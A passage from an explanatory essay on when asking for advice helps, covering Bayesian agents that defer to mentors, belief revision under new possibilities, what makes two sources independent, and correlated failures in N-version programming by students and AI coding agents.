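where μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, π(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and L is a constant. Borrowing his action from a similar situation x′ therefore costs little safety. The agent asks at random to learn how the mentor chooses, and also asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar. Over a long enough run, it avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does, and the share of decisions in which it asks falls towards zero.

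That share can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on requests in T decisions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million decisions is about 100,000 requests when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards. The agent's average shortfall per decision relative to the mentor goes to zero, and so does its rate of asking. Both papers measure success against the mentor, so if the mentor doesn't know that the bridge is gone, the agent can meet the guarantee and still go to the river.

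Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the Bayesian calculation but change the agent's beliefs. The agent gives some probability to every conceivable environment, so it can never rule out that a new event will bring the worst possible reward from then on. If that reward is bad enough, the expected value of going on alone in a novel situation falls below a fixed limit, and the agent hands control to a mentor. The method works only if the agent's starting beliefs include the true environment, and the calculations can be too hard to do in complex environments.

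### Reading the answer

Someone who asks the right person may still misunderstand the answer. Suppose the hiker meets the ranger, who says only, "Take the ridge." She tries to guess why. The worst problem in her table is a slippery bridge, and even then the river path is three hours quicker, so she thanks him and takes the river path anyway.

On this walk, she should do as he says. But if she only wanted a picnic on the near bank, the missing bridge would not matter, and obeying him would spoil her day. If he instead tells her the bridge is gone, she can decide correctly in either case, even though he does not know her plans.

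*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes a historical case with a similar gap. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They did not know that mosquitoes carried yellow fever, or that the bowls gave mosquitoes somewhere to breed. If a visitor had told them to empty the bowls without explaining why, they would have known of no benefit to weigh against the return of the ants.

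A prediction without an explanation can cause the same trouble. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor whose software predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. Heavy treatment might help her if the software learned from patients who received very little treatment, but palliative care may be better if it learned from patients who received the heaviest treatment. In their simulations, a perfectly rational decision maker with one wrong belief of this kind could do worse with the prediction than without it, even though the prediction model was sound.

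Once the asker hears the reason, she has to fit the new possibility into her beliefs. Karni and Vierø propose a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion. If A and B are two old possibilities that exclude each other, and P and P⁺ are her probabilities before and after, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose the hiker thought the bridge was 60 per cent likely to be dry and 40 per cent likely to be slippery. If she now thinks it is 50 per cent likely to be missing, the other probabilities fall to 30 and 20 per cent. The rule does not set the probability of the new possibility, which depends on how much she trusts the ranger.

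Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that this rule does not always hold. In one example, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. You had not thought of that, and it makes an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship. The rule would keep the ratio of those two probabilities the same.

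Defenders could say that you first become aware of the party, which leaves the ratios fixed, and in a second step learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens in the second step to justify the change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but argues that philosophers need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before they can say how to extend beliefs to it. Schipper (2025) allows a person who is slightly unsure of her old probabilities to abandon them when she becomes aware of something new. The practical lesson for an asker is to find out what else the new possibility affects, since a flood that took the bridge may have damaged the path as well.

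Hearing many verdicts does not make up for missing reasons. If the truth is among the hypotheses a Bayesian considers, enough evidence will normally lead her to it. Berk (1966) studied the case where it is not, in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, her beliefs then concentrate on whichever of her hypotheses is closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of what happens to the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

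Suppose the asker's model allows only two rates of harm, 1 per cent and 2 per cent, and she considers them equally likely. She asks the adviser about 100 acts chosen at random, and he says that 20 are harmful. By Bayes' rule, 2 per cent is now about 465,000 times as probable as 1 per cent. She becomes almost certain that the rate is 2 per cent, and at that rate advice still does not seem worth 3. The calculation compares the two rates only with each other, so it does not show that both are far too low. She would notice this at once if she compared the 20 harmful acts with the one or two she had expected.

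Berk also showed that beliefs may never settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the example of a fair coin and a model that allows only a 20 or 80 per cent chance of heads. After 54 heads and 46 tails, the odds in favour of 80 per cent are 65,536 to 1, although both hypotheses are equally wrong. An imbalance at least that large, in either direction, occurs almost half the time in 100 tosses, and later tosses can reverse the conclusion.

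### Advice in a strategy game

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested advice between AI models in Freeciv, a game in which players build and defend civilisations. One language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, made a plan, consulted an adviser once and could then revise the plan. The researchers ran each plan four times from the same saved position, for 20 turns each time.

In one game, the agent was under attack and had 83 gold. It planned to buy nothing and give up two undefended cities because it thought they were certain to fall. The adviser, Claude Opus 5, pointed out that the 100 per cent figure was the probability of losing a city *if* the enemy attacked it, and that an attack was not certain. It also suggested buying a defender for a third city. The agent bought the defender and moved a unit into one of the empty cities. It ended with an average of 3.75 cities and a score of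 124, compared with 1.75 and 102 under the original plan. When the agent reviewed its own plan without advice, it scored 109 and kept no more cities than before. Opus had been too optimistic about the original plan, but its explanation corrected the agent's misreading of the probability.

In another game, GPT-5.6 Sol put the chance of the agent losing any city at only 7 per cent, but still recommended raising taxes earlier and strengthening defences. The agent raised taxes with more gold still in reserve than Sol had suggested. It kept all eight cities and scored 171.5, but the original plan also kept all eight, produced more research and scored 179.5.

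The researchers picked these two games after seeing the results. Across all 36 games, advice from Opus improved the score by 1.3 points over self-review and advice from Sol by 1.4, but both confidence intervals include zero. Some of the advised plans were useful, though. When the researchers used trial runs to choose the best plan for each game, adding the advised plans to the options raised the score in further runs by 2.4 points (interval 0.8 to 4.2). Choosing by the advisers' forecasts alone produced no clear gain.

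## What it means for two sources to be independent

The patient with a tumour gained from asking a second doctor because that doctor's errors were independent of the first doctor's. If the second doctor had only repeated what he read in the first doctor's letter, the patient would have gained nothing by asking him. But people use the word "independent" for at least five conditions, and two doctors can meet one of them without meeting another.

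| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No communication | Neither source learns what the other thinks before answering. |
| Separate evidence | The sources base their answers on different observations. |
| Separate methods | The sources interpret evidence in different ways, which they did not learn from the same teachers or materials. |
| Independence given the truth | Once the truth is given, learning that one source erred does not change the probability that the other erred. |
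| Independence given the truth and the difficulty | The same is true among cases that are equally difficult. |

Independence given the truth is also called *conditional independence*. The *difficulty* of a case is the probability that a randomly chosen source gets it wrong.

Two radiologists who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they read copies of the same scan, because they rely on the same evidence. If the patient moved during the scan, the blur may look like a tumour to both of them.

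Two radiologists have separate evidence if each takes a new scan. But if the same professor taught both of them to read a certain harmless shadow as cancer, both will report cancer in any patient who has that shadow.

Two sources that use separate methods and don't affect each other can still fail together, because the same cases can be hard for both. Suppose one doctor looks for tumours by reading a scan and another by examining cells drawn out with a needle. Half of all tumours are small, and each method finds every large tumour but misses 40 per cent of the small ones. Out of 100 tumours, the scan misses 20, all of them small, and the needle misses 40 per cent of those 20, which is 8. The needle misses 20 per cent of tumours overall, so if the errors were independent given that a tumour is present, it would miss only 4 of those 20. Computer programs written by separate teams can fail on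 the same inputs for the same reason.

In this example the errors are independent given the truth and the difficulty, since the needle misses 40 per cent of small tumours whether or not the scan found them. Errors can also be independent given the truth alone but not given the difficulty as well. Suppose the scan tends to miss small tumours behind a rib and the needle tends to miss small ones elsewhere, so both miss only 4 tumours. The needle then misses 20 per cent of all tumours and 20 per cent of those the scan misses, so the errors are independent given the truth. Among small tumours, though, the needle misses 40 per cent overall and only 20 per cent of those the scan misses.

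The condition that matters to a patient depends on what she knows. If she doesn't know how difficult her case is, she needs to know how often both methods fail across all cases. If she knows that any tumour she has must be small, she should use the figures for small tumours.

### Why good sources agree

One good adviser's answer tells you something about what another will say, so independence between sources can't require their answers to be as unrelated as two coin tosses. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of two students, Beth and Chad, who each answer five out of six questions correctly. Since each is wrong on only a sixth of the questions, they must agree on at least two-thirds of them. They agree because both tend to find the right answer, which is also why they are worth asking. Barnett credits the point to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

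The test works better if the truth is held fixed. Let p be a statement in the exam, and let B and C mean that Beth and Chad believe it. Their opinions are independent in the useful sense if

P(C | B, p) = P(C | p) and P(C | B, not-p) = P(C | not-p)

Suppose the exam has 36 true-or-false questions and Beth and Chad meet this condition. On average, both will be right on 25 questions and both wrong on one, so an answer they agree on is right 25 times in 26, or 96 per cent of the time. Beth's answer alone is right 83 per cent of the time, and so is their shared answer if Chad copies her.

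Some pairs of sources are more useful than independent ones. If Beth and Chad are good at different topics, they may never make the same mistake. They would then agree on 24 of the 36 questions and be right every time they agreed. Barnett admits that this extreme case is unrealistic, but milder versions are plausible.

### Whether a copied opinion counts

Many philosophers have held that an opinion adds nothing if it depends completely on one you have already heard. Elga called this principle "completely uncontroversial", but Jennifer Lackey rejected it in 2013. As Barnett explains, she distinguishes *autonomous* dependence, in which a follower assesses how reliable the source is and watches for signs that it is wrong, from *non-autonomous* dependence, in which he simply repeats what he hears.

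Lackey argues that an autonomous follower's agreement adds support. She thinks no principle about dependence is needed to explain why agreement from a parrot, someone who would repeat even obvious falsehoods, adds nothing. A parrot is irrational and so is not an *epistemic peer*, a person as well informed and as good at reasoning about the question as the others.

One of Barnett's two replies is that some philosophers count people as peers if they are equally likely to be right. By that standard a parrot is his teacher's peer, because he is right whenever she is, but his opinion still adds nothing to hers.

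His second reply is a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody can misapply. If one of them says that a chicken is male, you should be 90 per cent confident, and you should be no more confident if a million of them say so, even if they all discovered the method separately. If one person with an equally good method based on head movements then says that the chicken is female, the two possibilities become equally likely.

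Barnett calls a second opinion *completely dependent* on the first if, before hearing either, you could be certain what the second would be given the first. He argues that such an opinion adds nothing, because you could have predicted it from the first. On this definition, it does not matter whether one person caused the other's belief.

Three cases help show where Lackey and Barnett differ. In the first, a disciple repeats whatever his teacher says, and both philosophers hold that he adds nothing to his teacher's testimony.

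The second is a disciple who would have objected to a mistake. Suppose the teacher is right five times in six, and the disciple accepts all her correct answers but notices half of her mistakes. In 12 answers she makes two mistakes on average, and he notices one. He therefore agrees with her 11 times, and she is right in 10 of them, so his agreement raises the probability that she is right from 83 to 91 per cent. Lackey would say that his opinion is dependent but still carries weight, while Barnett would say that it carries weight because it is not completely dependent. They agree about how much to believe and disagree mainly about whether to call the opinion dependent. Barnett partly concedes this when he says that the disciple still depends causally on the teacher.

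A disciple might also check his teacher's reputation but none of her answers. His agreement with her then suggests that he approved of her, which gives you some reason to trust her, but it adds nothing if you already knew that he approved. In Barnett's version, a student who has found Beth reliable falls ill and misses the exam, so he never copies her answers, but his good opinion of her is still evidence for them.

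The third case is two newspapers that print the same wire report, a story that a news agency sends to many papers. The editors may never have spoken, and neither paper copied the other. The second story adds no evidence, but a reader who does not know that both came from the agency may treat the papers as independent witnesses. If the agency is right five times in six, she will then be 96 per cent confident when she should be 83 per cent.

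Suppose the second newspaper prints four wire reports in five, depending on how much space it has. The reader can't be sure it will print a given report, so its story is not completely dependent on the first paper's. Its story still adds no evidence, because the amount of space has nothing to do with whether the report is true. Barnett recognises such cases. In his example, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. Chad's answer is hard to predict and usually right, but it is useless to anyone who has seen Beth's.

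So an opinion that you can fully predict adds nothing, but being unpredictable doesn't guarantee that an opinion adds anything. Lackey also denies that more independent opinions deserve more weight, and she is right if independence means unpredictability. The disciple who notices mistakes agrees with his teacher 92 per cent of the time, so he is more predictable than the newspaper, yet he is more useful. But her view does not explain why a million chicken experts count as one expert.

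### Counting believers

A formula in Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, covers all these cases. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y mean that a first and a second person believe it. The value of the second person's agreement depends on the ratio

P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not-H)

The ratio is how often the second source agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by how often it agrees when the first is wrong. Multiplying the odds in favour of H by this ratio gives the odds after the two sources agree. The table starts from a first source that is right five times in six, which gives odds of 5 to 1.

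| Second source | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Ratio | Probability after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 83% |
| Prints reports when there is space | 80% | 80% | 1 | 83% |
| Notices half the mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 | 91% |
| Independent given the truth | 83% | 17% | 5 | 96% |
| Never makes the same mistake | 80% | 0% | No limit | 100% |

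Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether she can go by the number on each side. If a guru has slavish followers, each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but none of them adds any evidence. Goldman calls such a follower a *non-discriminating reflector*, someone who is as likely to share the guru's belief when it is false as when it is true (a ratio of 1). Likewise, a rumour is no more credible when you hear it from a fourth person who accepted it uncritically.

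The number of people who hold a view can therefore mislead. Suppose a guru who is right five times in six has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes. Together they give odds of 5 to 1 for his view, the same as he would give alone. Two equally reliable opponents, whose errors are independent of his and of each other's given the truth, give odds of 25 to 1 against it. The two opponents are then five times as likely to be right as the guru and all his followers. Goldman criticises a model by the philosophers Lehrer and Wagner for missing this. The model gives weight to anyone who does better than a random device, so each new follower would pull the layperson further towards the guru.

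A second person who shares a belief adds evidence if she might have avoided the first person's mistake. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. She may have reached the belief without the first person's help, as a second eyewitness or a scientist with a separate experiment does. Or she may have listened to his reasons, looked for objections he had not considered, and found that they failed. Scientists often criticise one another's work in this way, so a layperson has good reason to trust a claim that nearly all of them accept. When scientists are more evenly divided, the layperson would need to know how reliable and independent the people on each side are, and usually doesn't.

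The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson could count experts anyway. If she has no evidence that one expert's opinion affects another's, she may assume that it does not. Goldman replied that this is a poor assumption to start from, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group. His reply seems right, since laypeople rarely see evidence of such influence.

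An adviser whose answer depends on other people's can still be the best one to ask. Barnett describes a student called Dawn who looks at three friends' answers and adopts the most popular one. If each friend is right five times in six and their errors are independent given the truth, Dawn is right 93 per cent of the time. She is therefore the best choice for someone who can ask only one of the four, although someone who has already heard from the three friends learns nothing more by asking her.

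### Asking the same person twice

A person who answers a question twice has the same evidence and methods both times, and she may remember her first answer. Her second answer can still be useful, because part of her error varies from one guess to the next.

The psychologists Vul and Pashler tested this in 2008. They asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. One group of 255 guessed again immediately, and another of 173 did so three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 471 and 140 psychology students in Leuven. The table gives the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses in percentage points.

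| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| 2008, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| 2014, immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| 2014, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four groups, the average of the two guesses was better than either guess, even though the second guess was worse than the first. The effect of waiting is less clear. In 2008, the average improved on the first guess by 47 when people answered again immediately and by 95 when they waited. In 2014, the improvements were 48 and 50.

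Waiting did seem to help in a much larger set of data. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018), van Dolder and van den Assem analysed 1.2 million guesses from contests at Dutch casinos, where visitors estimated the number of objects in a container shaped like a champagne glass. The correlation between a person's two guesses was more than 0.8 when they entered both at once, and about 0.5 when they waited several weeks. Since everyone in a contest was estimating the same number, the errors in the guesses were equally correlated. Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 per cent if people made them together, and by about 30 per cent if they made them more than five weeks apart. However, the players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

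The contests also show the limits of averaging one person's guesses. The analysis divides each error into a bias that everyone shares, a personal bias, and random scatter. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the scatter. Averaging different people's guesses also removes their personal biases, but neither removes the shared bias. The variance of the personal biases was about twice that of the scatter, so averaging even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be less accurate, on average, than averaging one guess from each of two people, once the effects of learning during the contest are excluded. In this model, one person's guesses are independent given the truth and her personal bias, but not given the truth alone.

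A person might do better if she used different knowledge for her second guess. In an experiment with historical dates, Herzog and Hertwig reported that averaging two guesses helped students more if they were told to assume their first guess was wrong than if they simply guessed again.

White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, found that this difference depended on the measure of accuracy. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20 per cent of the time, while those with the special instruction almost never did. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement across the 40 questions, and a repeated answer counts as no improvement. For 29 of the 51 students who simply guessed again, the median improvement was zero. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By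 that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years.

In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted that the advantage depends on the measure. They argued that people's reluctance to change their answers is real, so a measure of accuracy should reflect it. One measure shows how much a typical answer improves, and the other shows how large a typical error is. The experiment therefore leaves it uncertain whether the instruction helps.

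*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2025) reports two experiments, each with about 1,200 people, in which some participants made their second guess as a friend with very different opinions would. Their first and second guesses had a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.74 and 0.77 for people who guessed again as themselves. Their two guesses also fell on opposite sides of the truth about twice as often. On difficult questions, averaging the two guesses improved accuracy more when people had imagined the friend, but on easy questions imagining the friend reduced accuracy.

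For example, suppose the right answer is 50 per cent. If someone guesses 10 and then, answering as a friend would, guesses 60, the average is 35, which is much closer than the first guess. But if they guess 48 and then 80, the average is 64, which is much further away than the first guess. A low correlation between guesses is therefore not enough to make the second one useful. The correlation also falls when the second guess follows the truth less closely, and it would be zero if the second guess were random.

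## Why sources that never communicated err on the same cases

The scan and the needle both missed small tumours, although neither doctor knew the other's result. Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when they began to use *N-version programming* in aircraft controls and railway signals. Separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, the versions run on the same inputs, and the system takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that if each of two versions failed once in 1,000 cases, both would fail on the same case only once in a million.

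Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this hope is almost always too optimistic, even if the teams are completely separate. They wrote about programs, but the argument works for any kind of source:

1. Let the *difficulty function* θ(x) give the difficulty of case x, the chance that a random source gets it wrong.
2. A random source fails on a random case with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all cases, weighted by how often each case comes up.
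3. Choose two sources separately and give them the same case x. Each fails with probability θ(x), whatever the other does, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
4. On a random case, both therefore fail with probability E[θ²], the average of these squares.
5. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how much the quantity varies. So

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

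If two sources' failures were independent, both would fail on a case with probability E[θ]², the product of their failure rates, where θ is the probability that a source fails on a given case. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is positive unless every case that can come up is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee compare sources that fail on the same cases to two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time, and under another, equally common condition it lands tails 60 per cent of the time. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall. But the chance of two tails is 16 per cent under the first condition and 36 per cent under the second, which averages 26 per cent instead of the 25 per cent expected from two unrelated fair coins. The coins do not affect each other, but when one lands tails, the second condition is more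 likely to hold. In the same way, when one source fails, the case is more likely to be a hard one, so the other source is more likely to fail too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which difficulty varies much more. The table shows what would happen on average in 100,000 cases.

| Case | Times it comes up | Difficulty θ | One source fails | Two sources both fail |
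|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.6 | 240 | 144 |
| 4 | 450 | 0.7 | 315 | 220.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.3 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 580 | 370 |

Each source fails on 0.58 per cent of cases, and two sources fail together on 0.37 per cent. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 0.0034 per cent, or about three cases in 100,000 instead of 370. When one source fails, the other also fails 64 per cent of the time.

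High reliability therefore doesn't make independence more likely. If every case had a difficulty of 0.58 per cent, the failures would be independent. Here they are far from independent, because nearly all of them come from two rare cases that most sources get wrong.

Asking more sources helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because some cases are harder than others for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee imagined programs that fail on one case in 5,000 on average, where each of the hardest cases makes 10 per cent of programs fail. If the failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion cases. When difficulty varies in this way, it takes 17 programs to do as well.

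A vote can make things worse. If 60 per cent of sources get a case wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of a very large number of sources is almost certain to be wrong. Voting is sure to help on average if no case misleads more than half of the sources. An average source that is usually right doesn't guarantee this, because a few cases may still mislead most sources, as the missing bridge would mislead most hikers with the old map.

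The formula describes averages over all the sources one might have chosen, so two particular sources may never fail on the same case. Littlewood and colleagues add that θ is usually impossible to measure for a new task, because that would take many separate attempts at each case. The proof gives a reason to expect shared failures, but an experiment is needed to find out how common they are.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

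Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether some of the echoes fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

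Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new random cases. For each case, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

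The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

In Knight and Leveson's early analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so shared teachers do not explain the shared errors. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. The students also gave similar answers when a questionnaire asked which parts of the task were hardest, which fits the idea that difficulty depends partly on the case itself.

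The specification told programmers to compare angles with limited precision, but in one shared fault, four of them compared the cosines instead. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with rounded numbers, different angles can have cosines that look equal. This fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times.

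Another fault arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the others and zero if it does not. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and all 37 of those failures were on cases where the first program also failed.

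So two sources can make the same mistake and seldom fail together, and they can also fail together because of different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's later article, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reports that many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. Someone who wants to know whether two advisers are independent should therefore count the cases in which both were wrong, whatever their reasons.

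Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures in a million tests, from about 700 for a single program to about 40 for the majority. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed only about once. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, and no group could do better than the six programs that never failed.

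### What the critics got right

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, six teams made very few identical mistakes.

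Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the Los Angeles experiments that published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement for the study, and the students had already tested their own work. Both tasks were small by industry standards. The Los Angeles teams worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed the algorithms, while the programmers in Virginia and Irvine could choose their own, which allowed more variety.

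Knight and Leveson's best reply was that the critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA team that included one of the critics did test this, using 20 programs it had developed much as the critics recommended, and also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson accepted that using students was a real weakness, but all these experiments used students, and nobody had shown that professionals would make fewer mistakes in common.

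The critics had a better case about the size of the effect. Bishop (1995) suggests in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the missile task may be close to a worst case because of *error masking*. Many of the task's results are true if any one of several conditions is true, so if a program gets one condition wrong, the error shows only when all the others are false. Suppose two programs each get a condition wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, and the other conditions are all false in a tenth of cases. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1 per cent of cases. Both fail on 0.001 per cent, ten times the rate expected if their visible failures were independent, because their errors become visible on the same inputs.

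Later experiments used tasks with little masking, and joint failures still limited the gains. According to Bishop, a vote of three programs failed about a quarter as often as a single program in the NASA experiment, and about a thirteenth as often in a flight-control experiment. The flight-control teams worked under stricter rules and shared fewer mistakes, so the critics were right that a better process helps.

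In the NASA experiment, two quite different faults caused many joint failures. Both were in the part of the program that detects broken sensors, so both tended to show up when a sensor broke, which was a difficult case for any program, whatever its fault.

Sources can also make the same error because they were asked the same flawed question. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a nuclear reactor protection system. When the teams compared their finished programs, every remaining fault came from something missing or ambiguous in the specification. Five of these faults appeared in only one program, because the teams had guessed differently, but two appeared in two programs. If a specification clearly asks for the wrong thing, every team that follows it will be wrong. Similarly, if a patient gives two surgeons the same incomplete history,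 both may make the same mistake.

Bishop also shows that voting helps most when the sources are already good. If half of all programs are fault-free, the chance that at least two out of three are fault-free is also a half. If 90 per cent are fault-free, the chance rises to 97 per cent. Voting can still help when most of the programs have faults, provided they fail on different cases, but this benefit is harder to rely on.

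### AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI *coding agents*, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects software. The 69 attempts used various combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million main tests.

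Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The difference looks smaller than in 1986, partly because one very unreliable program raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected by chance.

Many programs made the same mistake on two of the 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They computed the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will hold them. Agents from several companies made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least one test, 81 failed exactly the same tests. Four students in the 1980s had made the mistake of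 comparing rounded angles, which also caused failures in programs written with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A single program failed 387 times on average, and a vote of three failed 131 times, which Ron and colleagues call strong evidence that the technique is useful. But much of the gain came from outvoting one program that produced 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

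About 68 per cent of the groups of three never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times. If two members of a group had the circle fault, they outvoted the third on almost every test where the fault mattered. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including all 11 that OpenAI's Codex agent had contributed, so anyone who could have identified one of those 27 would not have needed a vote.

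The missile task is only one problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three kinds of instruction, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. They then discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

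The average remaining program solved 88 per cent of problems completely. A vote among three programs raised this to 90 per cent, and a vote among five raised it to 91 per cent. These gains were only 43 and 44 per cent of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, the vote achieved 27 per cent of that gain. Using different programming languages helped a little, and changing the instructions made almost no difference.

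Programs shared more failures on *edge cases*, such as the largest input a problem allows, than on ordinary inputs, as one would expect from the difficulty function. Nogueira and colleagues calculated their standard of independence as if all the tests for a problem were equally hard, so some of the dependence they found must come from differences in difficulty between the tests. But difficulty that is the same for every model cannot explain why programs by the same model shared more failures than programs by different models. Models also seem to have weaknesses of their own, which matters too when people use one language model to judge another's answers.

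They also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, the solution depends on how values are arranged on a grid. Most of the 34 faulty programs for this problem had the same basic flaw, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. They used overall features, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the arrangement.

No combination of models beat the best single one. Programs by GPT-OSS alone solved 98 per cent of problems, while the best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97 per cent. The study did not include the largest models of its time, and stronger models may have different weaknesses. Still, its results agree with those of the missile experiments. Separate sources do not necessarily fail independently, and a vote is usually better than a source picked at random but may be worse than the best one.

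### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both sources come from the same population, so that the same cases are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the sources use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. On a given case x, both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). On a random case,

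P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the *covariance*, which is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two sources can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all tumours are deep and half are near the skin. Method A misses 18 per cent of the deep ones and 2 per cent of the others, and for method B the rates are reversed. Each misses 10 per cent overall, so if their failures were independent, both would miss the same 1 per cent of tumours.

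| Two doctors use | Both miss a deep tumour | Both miss a tumour near the skin | Both miss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 3.24% | 0.04% | 1.64% |
| A and B | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

Using different methods can be worthwhile even if the covariance between their difficulties is positive. On any case, the product of the two methods' difficulties is never more than the average of their squares. A pair with one source using method A and one using method B therefore fails together no more often than the average of a pair that uses only A and a pair that uses only B.

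The accuracy of each method still matters, though. Suppose method B missed 20 per cent of deep tumours and 30 per cent of those near the skin. B would still be worse on the tumours that A detects better, and the two methods would both miss 2.1 per cent of tumours, compared with 2.5 per cent if their errors were independent. But two doctors who each used A would both miss only 1.64 per cent, so the patient would do better to ask for A twice.

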